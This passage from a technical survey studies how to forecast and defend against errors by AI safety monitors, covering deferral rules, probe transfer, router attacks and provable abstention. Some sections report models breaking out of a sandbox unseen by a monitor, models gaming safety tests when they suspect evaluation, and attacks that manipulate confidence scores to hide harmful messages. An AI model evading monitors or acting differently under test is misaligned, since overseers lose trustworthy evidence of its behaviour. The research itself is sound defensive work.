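Difficulty and ability are easier to estimate for new monitors and items than the specific term is. Other monitors' records show how difficult an item is before the new monitor reads it, and an assessor can learn to estimate the difficulty of new items from their text. Ability is a single number, so a small sample is enough to estimate it. For a monitor that is right 85% of the time, 100 labelled messages give its accuracy to within about 7 percentage points. The specific term can differ for every pair of monitor and item, and the main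 way to learn it is from the new monitor's own verdicts on similar items.

The forecaster ranks items by difficulty. A monitor's ability raises or lowers all of the forecasts for that monitor together, so it affects their calibration but not their AUROC.

Each monitor needs at least two ability scores, one for harmful messages and one for harmless ones, because a filter that flags readily does well on harmful messages and badly on harmless ones. Estimating both scores requires a context set with many more harmful messages than ordinary traffic contains.

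The SafeRoute results described earlier allow a rough check of whether two real guards find the same exchanges difficult. Of 282 harmful exchanges, the small guard missed 95 and the large one missed 107. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 36 of the same exchanges, but they shared 73 misses. The large guard missed 77% of the exchanges that the small one missed, and only 18% of those that the small one caught. These two guards belong to the same family, and guards from different developers might share fewer misses. Any wrongly labelled exchanges would also count as shared misses. Even so, difficulty and overall ability don't easily explain why the small guard caught 34 exchanges that the large one missed.

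### Do failure predictors learn more than difficulty?

A forecaster can have a high AUROC just by recognising hard items. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary model that solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a forecaster based only on problem difficulty has an AUROC of 0.90, but it can't distinguish successful attempts at a problem from failed ones.

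They then tested predictors for coding agents, which are language models that fix software by reading files, editing code and running tests. The data covered 3,492 runs in which seven models attempted 500 real software issues once each, and 994 of the runs failed. During each run, the predictors estimated whether it would fail based on what the agent had done so far. Most were simple classifiers based on word frequencies, without access to the issue text or the model's name.

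AUROC compares pairs of runs, one failed and one successful, and Shi and Assunção separated these pairs by type. In most pairs, the two runs are on different issues. In the rest, both runs are on the same issue, and either the weaker model failed, as expected, or the stronger one did. The table gives results for the 2,840 runs still going after 20 steps.

| Score | All pairs | Same issue | Same issue, weaker model failed | Same issue, stronger model failed |
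|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model's overall failure rate | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Difficulty and failure rate | 0.929 | 0.718 | 0.869 | 0.317 |
| Predictor, last 8 steps | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| Predictor, whole run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

The difficulty score is the share of 16 other models that failed the issue. It ignores the run but does far better than the predictors, because 99.66% of the pairs compare different issues. On pairs from the same issue, the predictors did worse than guessing whenever the stronger model had failed, as would happen if they had mostly learned to recognise the weaker models' style. Adding a predictor's score to difficulty and failure rate changed the overall AUROC by an amount statistically equivalent to zero in all 18 versions tested.

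The difficulty score requires 16 other models' results on the same issue, so it isn't a practical forecaster, but it is useful for testing one. An operator with records from several monitors can score each test message by how many of the other monitors got it wrong, then check whether a forecaster adds any information beyond that score.

Shi and Assunção used a second dataset to separate bad luck from a model's particular weaknesses. In it, two older Llama models attempted 522 issues at least four times each. Issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, differences between runs for 42%, and a model's strengths or weaknesses on particular issues for only 4.6%. Some strengths did persist across runs. When the weaker model beat the stronger one on an issue in one half of the runs, it did so again in the other half 44% of the time, compared with 19% expected by chance. But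 this involved only about 15 issues, and choosing the better model for each issue from its past runs raised success on new runs by only 0.09 percentage points.

The shares for monitors are probably different. Judging by the repeated runs described earlier, a monitor's verdicts change much less between runs than a coding agent's results do. The specific term may be larger, because guards follow different policies. For example, ShieldGemma's misses on types of harm outside its policy are weak evidence of how hard those messages are for other guards.

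### A new model and 100 reference questions

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, built an assessor for language models that it had never seen. They called it a generic assessor, because a single one covers many models. For each question, it receives two kinds of information:

- features of the question, such as its embedding or its similarity to each reference question
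- the model's results on about 100 reference questions, recorded as a list of 1s and 0s

The assessor was trained on the records of many older models. To use it on a new model, an operator runs the model on the reference questions and adds the results to the features of each new question.

One of the two collections contained 37,529 reasoning questions and 14 OpenAI models. The assessor was trained on older models and tested on how well it forecast the success of four versions of GPT-4. The other collection covered 30 models from several companies. Its test models came from Anthropic and Meta, and its training set included no models from either company.

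On new questions of familiar kinds, the generic assessor did only slightly worse than assessors built separately for each test model. In the reasoning collection, each separate assessor had used its model's results on 26,270 questions, more than 260 times as many as the generic assessor used. The generic assessor almost always matched or beat two simpler forecasters, one that did not use the new model's results and one that did not use the older models. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

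The first of these simpler forecasters can learn only how hard questions are for models in general. Knowing the new model's overall ability wouldn't improve this forecaster's AUROC, so any improvement over it must come from knowing which kinds of question suit the new model. A hundred results can therefore reveal something about the specific term, at least for broad kinds of question.

The forecasts generally got worse when the questions were also of a new kind, such as arithmetic for an assessor trained on other kinds of reasoning. No method was consistently best, and on several of these tests one or both of the simpler forecasters beat the generic assessor. Assessors trained on the test model's own large record sometimes did badly too, so the new model wasn't the only problem. PredictaBoard's assessors, described earlier, also got worse on unfamiliar material.

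Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict, but also that better features could help. The later work on rated demands supports the second possibility, because those ratings held up much better on new benchmarks than word embeddings did. A monitor's operator would probably do better to describe messages by what makes them hard to judge, such as indirect wording or specialist knowledge, than by their topic.

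### Deferring to an expert not seen in training

Learning to defer has the same problem when the expert changes. If a hospital trains a system to pass difficult scans to one radiologist and another takes over the shift, the system may defer the wrong scans. Tailor and colleagues train a deferral rule on many experts and give it a context set of the current expert's past decisions. The rule still defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier, but it estimates the expert's chance of being right from the context set. One version of their method gives more weight to past decisions on inputs similar to the current one.

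Suppose that half of all guards are right on 90% of messages in some dialect and the other half are right on only 50%. Without a context set, the best forecast of a new guard's accuracy on the dialect is 70%. If the context set is ten labelled messages in the dialect and the new guard is right on nine of them, there is a 98% chance that it belongs to the more accurate half, and the forecast rises to 89%. A first filter that is right on 80% of these messages should defer to the guard if the forecast is 89%, but not if it is 70%.

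Tailor and colleagues report good results on everyday images, traffic signs and skin lesions, even when the experts differed widely. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduces the data required from each training expert by generating artificial decisions from a few real ones. On three datasets, the method performed nearly as well as a system with full information.

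Both methods assume that the new expert comes from the same population as the experts they were trained on. This is reasonable for radiologists, who have similar training. It is also plausible for a new version of a familiar guard, but much less plausible for a guard that works differently, such as one that reasons at length when all the earlier guards gave one-word verdicts.

### Training on a deliberate mismatch

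The methods so far deal mainly with new systems. A method from 2022 prepares a forecaster for new kinds of input instead. Qu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation*, trained a separate network to judge whether an image model's predictions were right. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Choose two batches of examples that differ on purpose. One is the virtual training set and the other is the virtual test set.
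2. Take a trial step on the first batch, which changes the forecaster's parameters from $\phi$ to $\phi'=\phi-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\phi)$.
3. Measure the loss of the trial version on the second batch, $L_{\text{test}}(\phi')$.
4. Discard the trial version, and update the original parameters to reduce both losses:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\beta\nabla\big[L_{\text{train}}(\phi)+L_{\text{test}}(\phi')\big].$$

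If the forecaster learns a shortcut that works only on the first batch, the loss on the second batch stays high, and the update steers it away from the shortcut. The way the batches differ alternates between rounds. In odd rounds, the share of right predictions in the second batch is chosen at random between 0% and 100%. In even rounds, the two batches contain images of different visual styles.

The main task was estimating distances from a single photograph of a road. The table gives AUROCs for judging whether a prediction was right, with and without the method.

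| Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Distances, same dataset as training (KITTI) | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| Distances, different dataset (CityScapes) | 0.400 | 0.601 |
| Distances, thick fog, after extra training on clear CityScapes images | 0.801 | 0.938 |
| Object recognition (ImageNet) | 0.737 | 0.786 |

The method made almost no difference on familiar road images and a large difference on unfamiliar ones. On the new dataset, it raised the forecaster's AUROC from 0.400, which is worse than guessing, to 0.601, which is still poor. Each of the two kinds of mismatch also helped on its own, raising the AUROC to 0.509 with one and 0.524 with the other.

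The first kind seems especially relevant to monitors. The image model was right on 99.8% of the KITTI training data, so a forecaster trained on its record has very few errors to learn from, as would one trained on the record of a good filter. An operator could apply the method to an assessor by varying the share of misses and by putting whole categories in separate batches, such as insults in one and planted instructions in the other. This would prepare the assessor only for differences that the operator can build from existing data, and a new disguise might not resemble any of them.

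### LEMON moves a monitor to a new model

Probes are also difficult to use on new models, because the same position in two networks' activations can mean different things. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for attention maps, which record how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, and each head produces its own map. In one example, the researchers measured a known sign of fabricated content in all 1,024 heads of two models and found a correlation of only 0.04 between heads in matching positions.

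LEMON is a network that reads all of a model's attention maps and largely ignores the order of the heads, so it can learn a pattern in one model and recognise it in another model where different heads produce it. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five of six language models and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each model had been the test model once. The table gives average AUROCs.

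| | Fabricated content | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| LEMON, better version for each task | 0.694 | 0.650 |
| Best alternative | 0.598 | 0.585 |
| Probe on activations | 0.514 | 0.472 |

The ordinary probe was close to guessing on both tasks, which suggests that operators can't simply move a probe from one model to another.

LEMON transfers a monitor to new models but doesn't forecast a monitor's errors. In the first task, it checks for fabricated content while the model is writing. The jailbreak task is closer to forecasting, because LEMON reads only the prompt and predicts whether the model will comply with a harmful request that has a disruptive string of text attached. But that is a prediction of the model's failure, and a monitor could still judge the prompt correctly.

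If the monitor is a language model, the same design could in principle use the monitor's attention maps to predict its errors. Engineers would train it on several monitors' right and wrong verdicts, then apply it to a new monitor. Bar-Shalom and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't compare LEMON with a difficulty score on the jailbreak task. Some requests may succeed against most models, so part of LEMON's AUROC of 0.650 could come from recognising those requests. Checking how often each request succeeded against the other five models would show how much of the AUROC comes from this.

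### When the monitored model suspects a test

Some monitors read what an AI agent does, so a new agent can change a monitor's reliability even if the monitor stays the same. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than its researchers expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the findings for a wider audience.

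One test measured how often models could break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can do, without setting off a monitor that checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. Part of the increase may come from greater skill at breaking out rather than from the monitor missing more. But a forecaster fitted to earlier models' attempts would probably have overestimated the monitor's reliability.

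Testing a monitor on the new agent before release may not solve the problem, because the agent may notice the test and behave differently. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 were linked to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the same post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. The journalist Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within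 a few months.

If an agent disguises its misbehaviour more often in real use than in tests, the monitor's miss rate rises. A forecaster that can tell open from disguised misbehaviour could still be accurate on each item, and the operator could correct the average by reweighting the test results. But if the agent never uses a certain disguise in tests, there are no examples of it to reweight.

Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct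 purpose or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. An operator therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse.

Measuring test awareness isn't enough either. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking any such measure, including a probe, requires data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a way to make tests more realistic by taking recent real conversations, removing identifying details and having the new model continue from the original opening. A monitor's verdicts on these continuations could give its forecaster a more realistic record. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such data because users' conversations are private.

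An operator with access to live traffic can also label a random sample of it, but misses are so rare there that training or testing a forecaster would require a very large sample.

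## When an adversary targets the forecaster

Labelling live traffic shows an operator how well a forecaster does on the messages people already send, but an adversary who studies the forecaster can write a different kind of message. Suppose a chat filter misses a certain disguise, and the forecaster makes up for this by sending disguised messages to a stronger monitor. The adversary then needs only one disguised message that the forecaster rates as easy for the filter.

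### What the adversary wants, knows and can change

An adversary may make a hard case look easy so that it stays with the weaker monitor, or make ordinary messages look hard to overload the stronger monitor or human reviewers. An adversary may also do both at once to make the ranking by confidence worthless. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, treat all such attacks as combinations of raising and lowering confidence.

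An adversary can also flood the review queue to help hide a hard case. Suppose reviewers can read 50 messages a day, and the forecaster sends them 50, including five that the filter missed. If the adversary adds 450 harmless messages with equally low forecasts, and the reviewers choose at random, they will read a tenth of the queue and overlook an average of 4.5 of the five misses.

Adversaries also differ in what they know and which messages they can alter. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who know a router's internals, people who see only its scores, and people who have access to neither. A user can change only their own messages, while someone who intercepts traffic can also add text to other people's.

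Forecasts can help an adversary find inputs that the monitor probably gets wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could exploit such predictions, but they expect a net benefit because developers can use the same predictions to fix weaknesses before release. After release, operators therefore have a reason to keep a forecaster's scores private.

### When the monitored model is the adversary

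An AI agent that wants to hide misbehaviour writes much of what its monitor reads, so it may be able to manipulate forecasts of the monitor's reliability. Pacchiardi and colleagues ban forecasters that use a model's outputs, as described earlier, partly to prevent this kind of manipulation. They compare the danger to training on human feedback, which can make a model's answers more persuasive without making them more correct.

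In their benchmark, the forecaster predicts the success of the same model that might manipulate it. With a safety monitor, the agent is usually a separate model, and its output is the monitor's input. A forecaster that ignores this output can use only the agent's task. The agent can't mislead it by rewording a report, but the forecaster can't distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one on the same task. Ignoring the output also doesn't protect against a malicious user, because the user writes the input.

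*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies monitors in mobile phone networks that decide when a safe fallback should take over from a learned controller. If a monitor reads only the messages of the agents it watches, it can't tolerate even one corrupted channel. In the example network, three measurements that the adversary couldn't influence raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

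For a software agent, the equivalent might be a server's own record of which files changed, rather than the agent's account of its work. But even accurate records can mislead. Al-Eryani points out that a phone can deliberately create a condition and then report it truthfully, so checking whether the report is authentic will find nothing wrong.

### Right verdicts, useless ranking

An adversary can make a forecaster useless without making the monitor less accurate. Suppose a monitor makes 5 errors in 100 verdicts, all among the 10 verdicts it is least confident in. The operator sends those 10 to reviewers, who correct the errors. An adversary then changes the confidence scores, but not the verdicts, so that the 5 errors become the monitor's most confident verdicts.

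| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Errors among the 10 reviewed | 5 | 0 |
| Errors among the other 90 | 0 | 5 |
| Error rate among the other 90 | 0% | 5.6% |

After the attack, reviewing 10 verdicts at random would work better, because it would leave an average error rate of 5%. An operator who tracks only the monitor's accuracy would see no change. According to Ledda and colleagues, Galil and El-Yaniv were the first to study this kind of attack, and kept the predicted labels the same so that users wouldn't notice it.

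Ledda and colleagues tested how well uncertainty scores could separate objects that image classifiers had learned to recognise from unfamiliar kinds of objects. Small changes to the images of unfamiliar objects lowered one classifier's AUROC from 0.840 to 0.348, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The AUROCs of five other classifiers fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. All six had been trained to resist altered images.

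The confidence a language model states in words is vulnerable too. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) found that small changes that preserved a question's meaning could make stated confidence misleading and often changed the answer. Common defences were mostly ineffective or counterproductive.

The evidence on safety monitors is less direct. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 datasets, and tested some of these guards on prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards. On these prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 13.4 points of the calibration error. By the study's definition of calibration error,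 the rest must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence suggested. The attacks therefore seem to have lowered WildGuard's confidence in many correct verdicts, which would send more of them to review.

*D²-Monitor*, the cascade that counts a probe's hesitant steps, shows a similar effect. It sends mostly adversarial prompts to its larger probe, and the paper describes this as a targeted defence. But the people who wrote those prompts were trying to evade safety classifiers, not the rule that counts hesitations. Someone who knew the rule would look for a prompt that the simple probe judges safe at every step.

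### Attacks on routers

Zhang, Xu and colleagues attacked four routers that predict from a question whether a stronger chatbot, GPT-4o, would answer it better than a weaker one, Mixtral-8x7B. The routers make this forecast from the input alone, before either chatbot runs, though they choose between chatbots rather than monitors. Without an attack, each router sent half the questions to each chatbot.

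The adversary could add text in front of a question. An attack succeeded if it moved a question to the chatbot the adversary wanted. The table gives average success rates across the four routers, with the range in brackets.

| Adversary's aim | Sees the router's scores | Sees neither scores nor internals |
|---|---|---|
| Send maths questions to the stronger chatbot | 93% (86–99%) | 68% (41–90%) |
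| Send maths questions to the weaker chatbot | 63% (10–95%) | 41% (18–77%) |
| Send harmful requests to the weaker chatbot | 42% (9–92%) | 31% (10–63%) |

The right-hand column may overstate what an outsider could do, because the researchers used the same four routers to prepare those attacks.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, but that figure fits only the attacks meant to raise costs. They suggest that any added text tends to make a question look more complex, which pushes it towards the stronger chatbot. This should help cascades of monitors, where the more dangerous attack usually aims to keep a message with the weaker monitor. But the protection is unreliable, since on the most vulnerable router the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from 42.8% to 73.4%.

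The paper's defence, also called RerouteGuard, is a small detector that runs before the router. It compares each new question with four ordinary ones and decides by majority vote whether it belongs with them. It caught nearly every attack in the main tests, which used new examples of the three kinds of attack it was trained on. It also blocked about 4% of genuinely complex questions. If one question in a thousand were an attack, blocking even 2.5% of ordinary questions would mean about 25 wrongly blocked questions for each attack caught.

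The researchers then tested adversaries who knew about the detector. Those who could see only its scores never succeeded, while those with full access to it succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, depending on the router. The tests used one version of each attack, and the attacks were meant to raise costs, so the results don't show how well the detector would stop someone from hiding a hard case.

### Training the deferral rule to resist changes

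Another defence is to train the deferral rule so that small changes to an input can't alter its decision. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARD, a method for systems whose models and experts are already trained. The paper covers untargeted attacks, which send an input to any unsuitable expert, and targeted attacks, which send it to an expert the adversary chooses. That might be a weak expert, or a business partner who earns a fee for each case.

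With two monitors, SARD's loss is fairly simple. Let $c_1$ be the cost of using the weaker monitor on an input and $c_2$ the cost of using the stronger one, including the price of the call. The deferral rule computes a score $d(x)$ and calls the stronger monitor when the score is positive. For each training example, the loss is

$$c_1\ln\!\left(1+e^{-d(x)/\rho}\right)+c_2\ln\!\left(1+e^{d(x)/\rho}\right)+\nu\,(c_1+c_2)\max_{x'}\left|d(x')-d(x)\right|.$$

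The first two terms train the rule to choose the option with the lower loss. If only the weaker monitor is wrong, $c_1$ is large and training raises $d(x)$. The last term penalises the largest change in the score that any altered input $x'$ within a fixed distance of $x$ can cause. The constants $\rho$ and $\nu$ balance good decisions on ordinary inputs against stability under attack.

Montreuil and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose training brings the deferral rule's loss within $\varepsilon_1$ of the lowest possible value, and the main model's own error is within $\varepsilon_0$ of its lowest possible value. If the rule and the model are flexible enough, the system's expected cost under the worst allowed changes is within

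$$\varepsilon_0+C\varepsilon_1$$

of the best that any deferral rule could achieve under the same changes, where $C$ is a constant. This doesn't mean that the best achievable cost is low, or that any particular decision is safe.

The guarantee also covers only changes within the fixed distance. That limit makes sense for images, where an adversary may want the changes to be invisible. It fits messages less well, because a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. The proof also assumes that the changes affect the deferral rule but not the experts' answers, so the guarantee doesn't cover a disguise that misleads both the rule and the weaker monitor.

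The experiments compared SARD with standard deferral rules. In the image test, three simulated experts were each right 94% of the time on their own categories, and one covered only a few. For house prices, the table gives the error, so lower is better.

| | No attack | Untargeted attack | Attack towards the weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, standard rule | 72.8% right | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Images, SARD | 67.0% right | 49.8% | 64.8% |
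| House prices, standard rule | 0.17 error | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| House prices, SARD | 0.17 error | 0.17 | 0.18 |

On images, SARD lowers accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when there is no attack. At these rates, it raises overall accuracy only if untargeted attacks make up more than about 15% of inputs, or attacks towards the weak expert more than about 10%. Few services receive that many attacks, but overall accuracy is a poor guide for a safety monitor because a few messages chosen by an attacker may do most of the harm.

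The adversary in these tests knew which expert was weak, but the tests used the same two kinds of attack SARD was designed to resist. They therefore don't show what an adversary could do by looking for a way around it.

### More accuracy under attack, worse ranking

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a classifier resist altered inputs. During training, an algorithm looks for small changes that make the classifier fail, and the classifier learns from the altered examples. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) asked whether this also protects the confidence ranking. They compared several methods on image classifiers, using the same architectures, data and attacks for each.

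Their main measure of ranking is AUGRC, a relative of AURC that counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs and averages over every level of coverage. Lower values are better. Averaged over unaltered and attacked images, a newer method called IKL-AT was more accurate than standard adversarial training (69.90% against 68.05%) but had a worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85). Fewer errors should lower AUGRC, so IKL-AT must have ranked inputs less well.

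The effect is clearer with accuracy separated from ranking. If $e$ is the error rate and $A$ is the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, then

$$\text{AUGRC}=e\left[(1-e)(1-A)+\frac e2\right].$$

Solving for $A$ gives the last two columns of this table, which uses Sournac and colleagues' results with the simplest form of data augmentation.

| Training method | Accuracy under attack | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC under attack |
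|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 0.87 | 0.975 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 0.86 | 0.97 |

IKL-AT gained 4.6 points of accuracy under attack over standard adversarial training, but ranked its errors less well on both kinds of image.

EV-AT, or evidential adversarial training, is Sournac and colleagues' own method. The classifier gives each possible answer an amount of evidence $\alpha$, and an answer's probability is its share of the total. Evidence of 9 for "harmful" and 1 for "safe" gives a 90% chance of harm. So does evidence of 90 and 10, but with a larger total behind it. Training minimises

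$$L_{\text{labels}}+\beta\,D(\ln\alpha,\ln\alpha').$$

The first term rewards correct, well-supported answers on unaltered inputs. The second measures how far the evidence moves, from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$, when an algorithm alters the input to shift the evidence as much as possible. If no $\ln\alpha$ moves by more than 0.1, a probability of 60% can't fall below about 49%. Training encourages this stability but doesn't guarantee it.

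Averaged over unaltered and attacked images, EV-AT reached an accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52, both the best in the comparison. The table suggests that much of its advantage over standard adversarial training comes from making fewer errors, since the two methods' rankings were about equally good.

All three methods ranked errors better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, probably because the main test attack is designed only to make the classifier wrong, not confidently wrong, so many of the errors it causes have low confidence. EV-AT's training included an attack on its evidence, but the main tests didn't include an adversary who tried to produce confident errors.

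Ledda and colleagues did test that kind of adversary, on 23 adversarially trained image classifiers. They concluded that adversarial training partly protects uncertainty scores as well as answers, which seems to conflict with Sournac and colleagues' finding. But the two studies measured different things. Ledda and colleagues measured how far an adversary could move the uncertainty score on each image, and a score that barely moves can still rank errors badly. Even by their measure, a classifier's accuracy under attack did not reliably predict how well its uncertainty scores would hold up. One classifier was right on 63.9% of attacked images and another on 52.5%, yet an adversary could move the first one's uncertainty almost three times as far.

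### Why a measured error rate doesn't limit an adversary

Let $f(x)$ be the chance that a harmful message $x$ gets past both the monitor and the forecaster. A test on ordinary traffic measures an average over the harmful messages that people happen to send. An adversary can choose the best message from the set $A$ of those that serve their purpose:

$$\text{measured rate}=\sum_x P(x)\,f(x)\qquad\qquad\text{adversary's rate}=\max_{x\in A}f(x).$$

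In the earlier example of someone who keeps resending a successful message, the adversary's success rate is 100%, however rare that message is in the test. More test data makes the measured rate more precise but doesn't change this. Al-Eryani draws the same distinction for network monitors, where engineers can use the rate of random errors to derive a limit on risk, but errors chosen by an adversary have no such rate. Methods such as PQ learning can limit errors on arbitrary inputs, but only by abstaining on some of them.

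Adding a second forecaster to guard the first has the same problem. Suppose each forecaster wrongly trusts the monitor on 1% of harmful messages, and their mistakes are unrelated. In ordinary traffic, both would be wrong about only one harmful message in 10,000. But if an adversary can phrase a harmful request in a million ways, both would be wrong about roughly 100 of them. A third forecaster with the same error rate and unrelated mistakes would reduce that to about one.

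In practice, forecasters often share weaknesses. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues combined their four routers by vote, attacks still moved 99% to 100% of simple questions to the stronger chatbot. A second forecaster can still be worthwhile, because the adversary has to search longer and use more resources. The RerouteGuard detector stopped every adversary who saw only its scores. But the detector is also a classifier that makes mistakes, and adversaries with full access found some.

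### Random review

An operator can set a minimum chance of review that doesn't depend on any forecast. If each input has a probability $r$ of going to a reviewer, the chance of at least one review in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

With $r=5\%$, the chance is 64% after 20 attempts, 90% after 45 and 99% after 90. An adversary can't lower these figures by rewording messages, as long as the operator makes each random choice after the message arrives and keeps it secret. The forecaster can still send further inputs to review, so the floor only adds to what the forecaster catches.

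The floor is weak against an adversary who needs to succeed only once. A single harmful message has a 95% chance of escaping random review, and on average 19 attempts go unreviewed before a reviewer sees one. Reviewers must also recognise the harm, and if they do so in 80% of the harmful messages they see, the chance of catching at least one of 20 falls from 64% to 56%. If a stronger monitor does the reviewing instead of a person, the adversary may be able to fool it every time. An adversary who uses a new account for each attempt loses only one account when a reviewer catches a message, unless the operator can link the accounts.

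Reviewing some verdicts at random leaves less capacity for those the forecaster selects. In the earlier example, the operator could review the 5 least confident verdicts and 5 chosen at random from the other 95. After the attack, this would find an average of only 0.26 of the 5 errors in each batch of 100. Over 20 such batches it would find about five errors, while reviewing only the least confident verdicts would find none. The monitor would have made all five with high confidence, so the operator would learn from them that the ranking had failed.

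## Abstaining safely when inputs can be anything

Random review gives an operator a chance of catching an adversary, but it doesn't limit how many of the unreviewed verdicts are wrong. Such a limit is possible, even on inputs an adversary chose, if the classifier may abstain and can see the new inputs before deciding which to accept. Unlike the tested thresholds described earlier, this guarantee doesn't need the new inputs to be exchangeable with the labelled ones. It needs other assumptions, most of which fit a deployed monitor badly.

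### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call the problem PQ learning. $P$ is a familiar source of inputs, such as last year's messages, and $Q$ is any other source. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled examples from $Q$. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which to accept the classifier's verdict. If $f(x)$ is the correct label, the learner has to keep two rates low:

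$$\text{err}_Q=P_{x\sim Q}\big(h(x)\neq f(x)\text{ and }x\in S\big)\qquad\qquad \text{rej}_P=P_{x\sim P}\big(x\notin S\big).$$

The error rate $\text{err}_Q$ is the share of all inputs from $Q$ that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, so it can be much lower than selective risk. If the classifier accepts a tenth of the inputs and $\text{err}_Q$ is 1%, it is wrong on one in ten of the inputs it accepts.

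The rejection rate is measured on $P$ because no fixed limit on rejections is possible for $Q$. If every new message is in a language that the labelled data doesn't contain, the classifier may have to reject them all. Limiting rejections on $P$ still rules out the trivial solution of rejecting everything.

The unlabelled examples are essential because the resending attack described earlier still works if the operator fixes $S$ in advance. In a batch, hundreds of near-copies of a once rare message stand out, even if each looks ordinary alone. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters, filling half of a test set with slightly altered copies of a few images that a classifier got wrong. A method that chose what to reject without seeing the test set failed on these copies, although it had worked well on unfamiliar capital letters. A simple classifier trained to tell test images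 from training images could reject most of the copies while rejecting few familiar letters.

### Rejectron on a single score

Suppose a chat filter gives each message a score from 0 to 100 and flags those at or above a threshold. Some threshold separates harmful messages from harmless ones without error, but nobody knows which. Among 1,000 labelled messages, the harmless ones score 40 or less and the harmful ones 60 or more. A new batch of 1,000 unlabelled messages includes 30 that score above 40 but below 50, and 150 that score at least 50 but below 60.

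Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, would handle this batch as follows, with an error limit $\varepsilon$ of 5%:

1. Fit a rule $h$ to the labelled messages. Any threshold above 40 and up to 60 fits, and the filter uses 50.
2. Among the rules that agree with $h$ on every labelled message, find the one that disagrees with it on the most accepted messages in the new batch. A threshold of 60 disagrees on 150 messages, or 15% of the batch.
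3. If the disagreement is above $\varepsilon$, reject all inputs on which the two rules disagree. Here these are the scores from 50 up to 60.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on what remains, and stop when no rule disagrees on more than $\varepsilon$ of the batch. The best remaining rival is a threshold just above 40, which disagrees on 30 messages, or 3%, so the algorithm stops.

The filter now uses its verdicts on scores below 50 and on scores of 60 or more. At worst, the correct threshold is just above 40 and the filter misses 30 harmful messages, which is within the limit.

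The limit holds for any batch because the correct rule also fits the labelled data. If the filter accepted and misclassified more than 5% of the batch, the correct rule would disagree with it on all of those messages, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejections of familiar messages stay rare because the algorithm never rejects a labelled example, and new messages from the same source tend to resemble the labelled ones. Each round rejects more than 5% of the batch, so the algorithm runs for fewer than 20 rounds.

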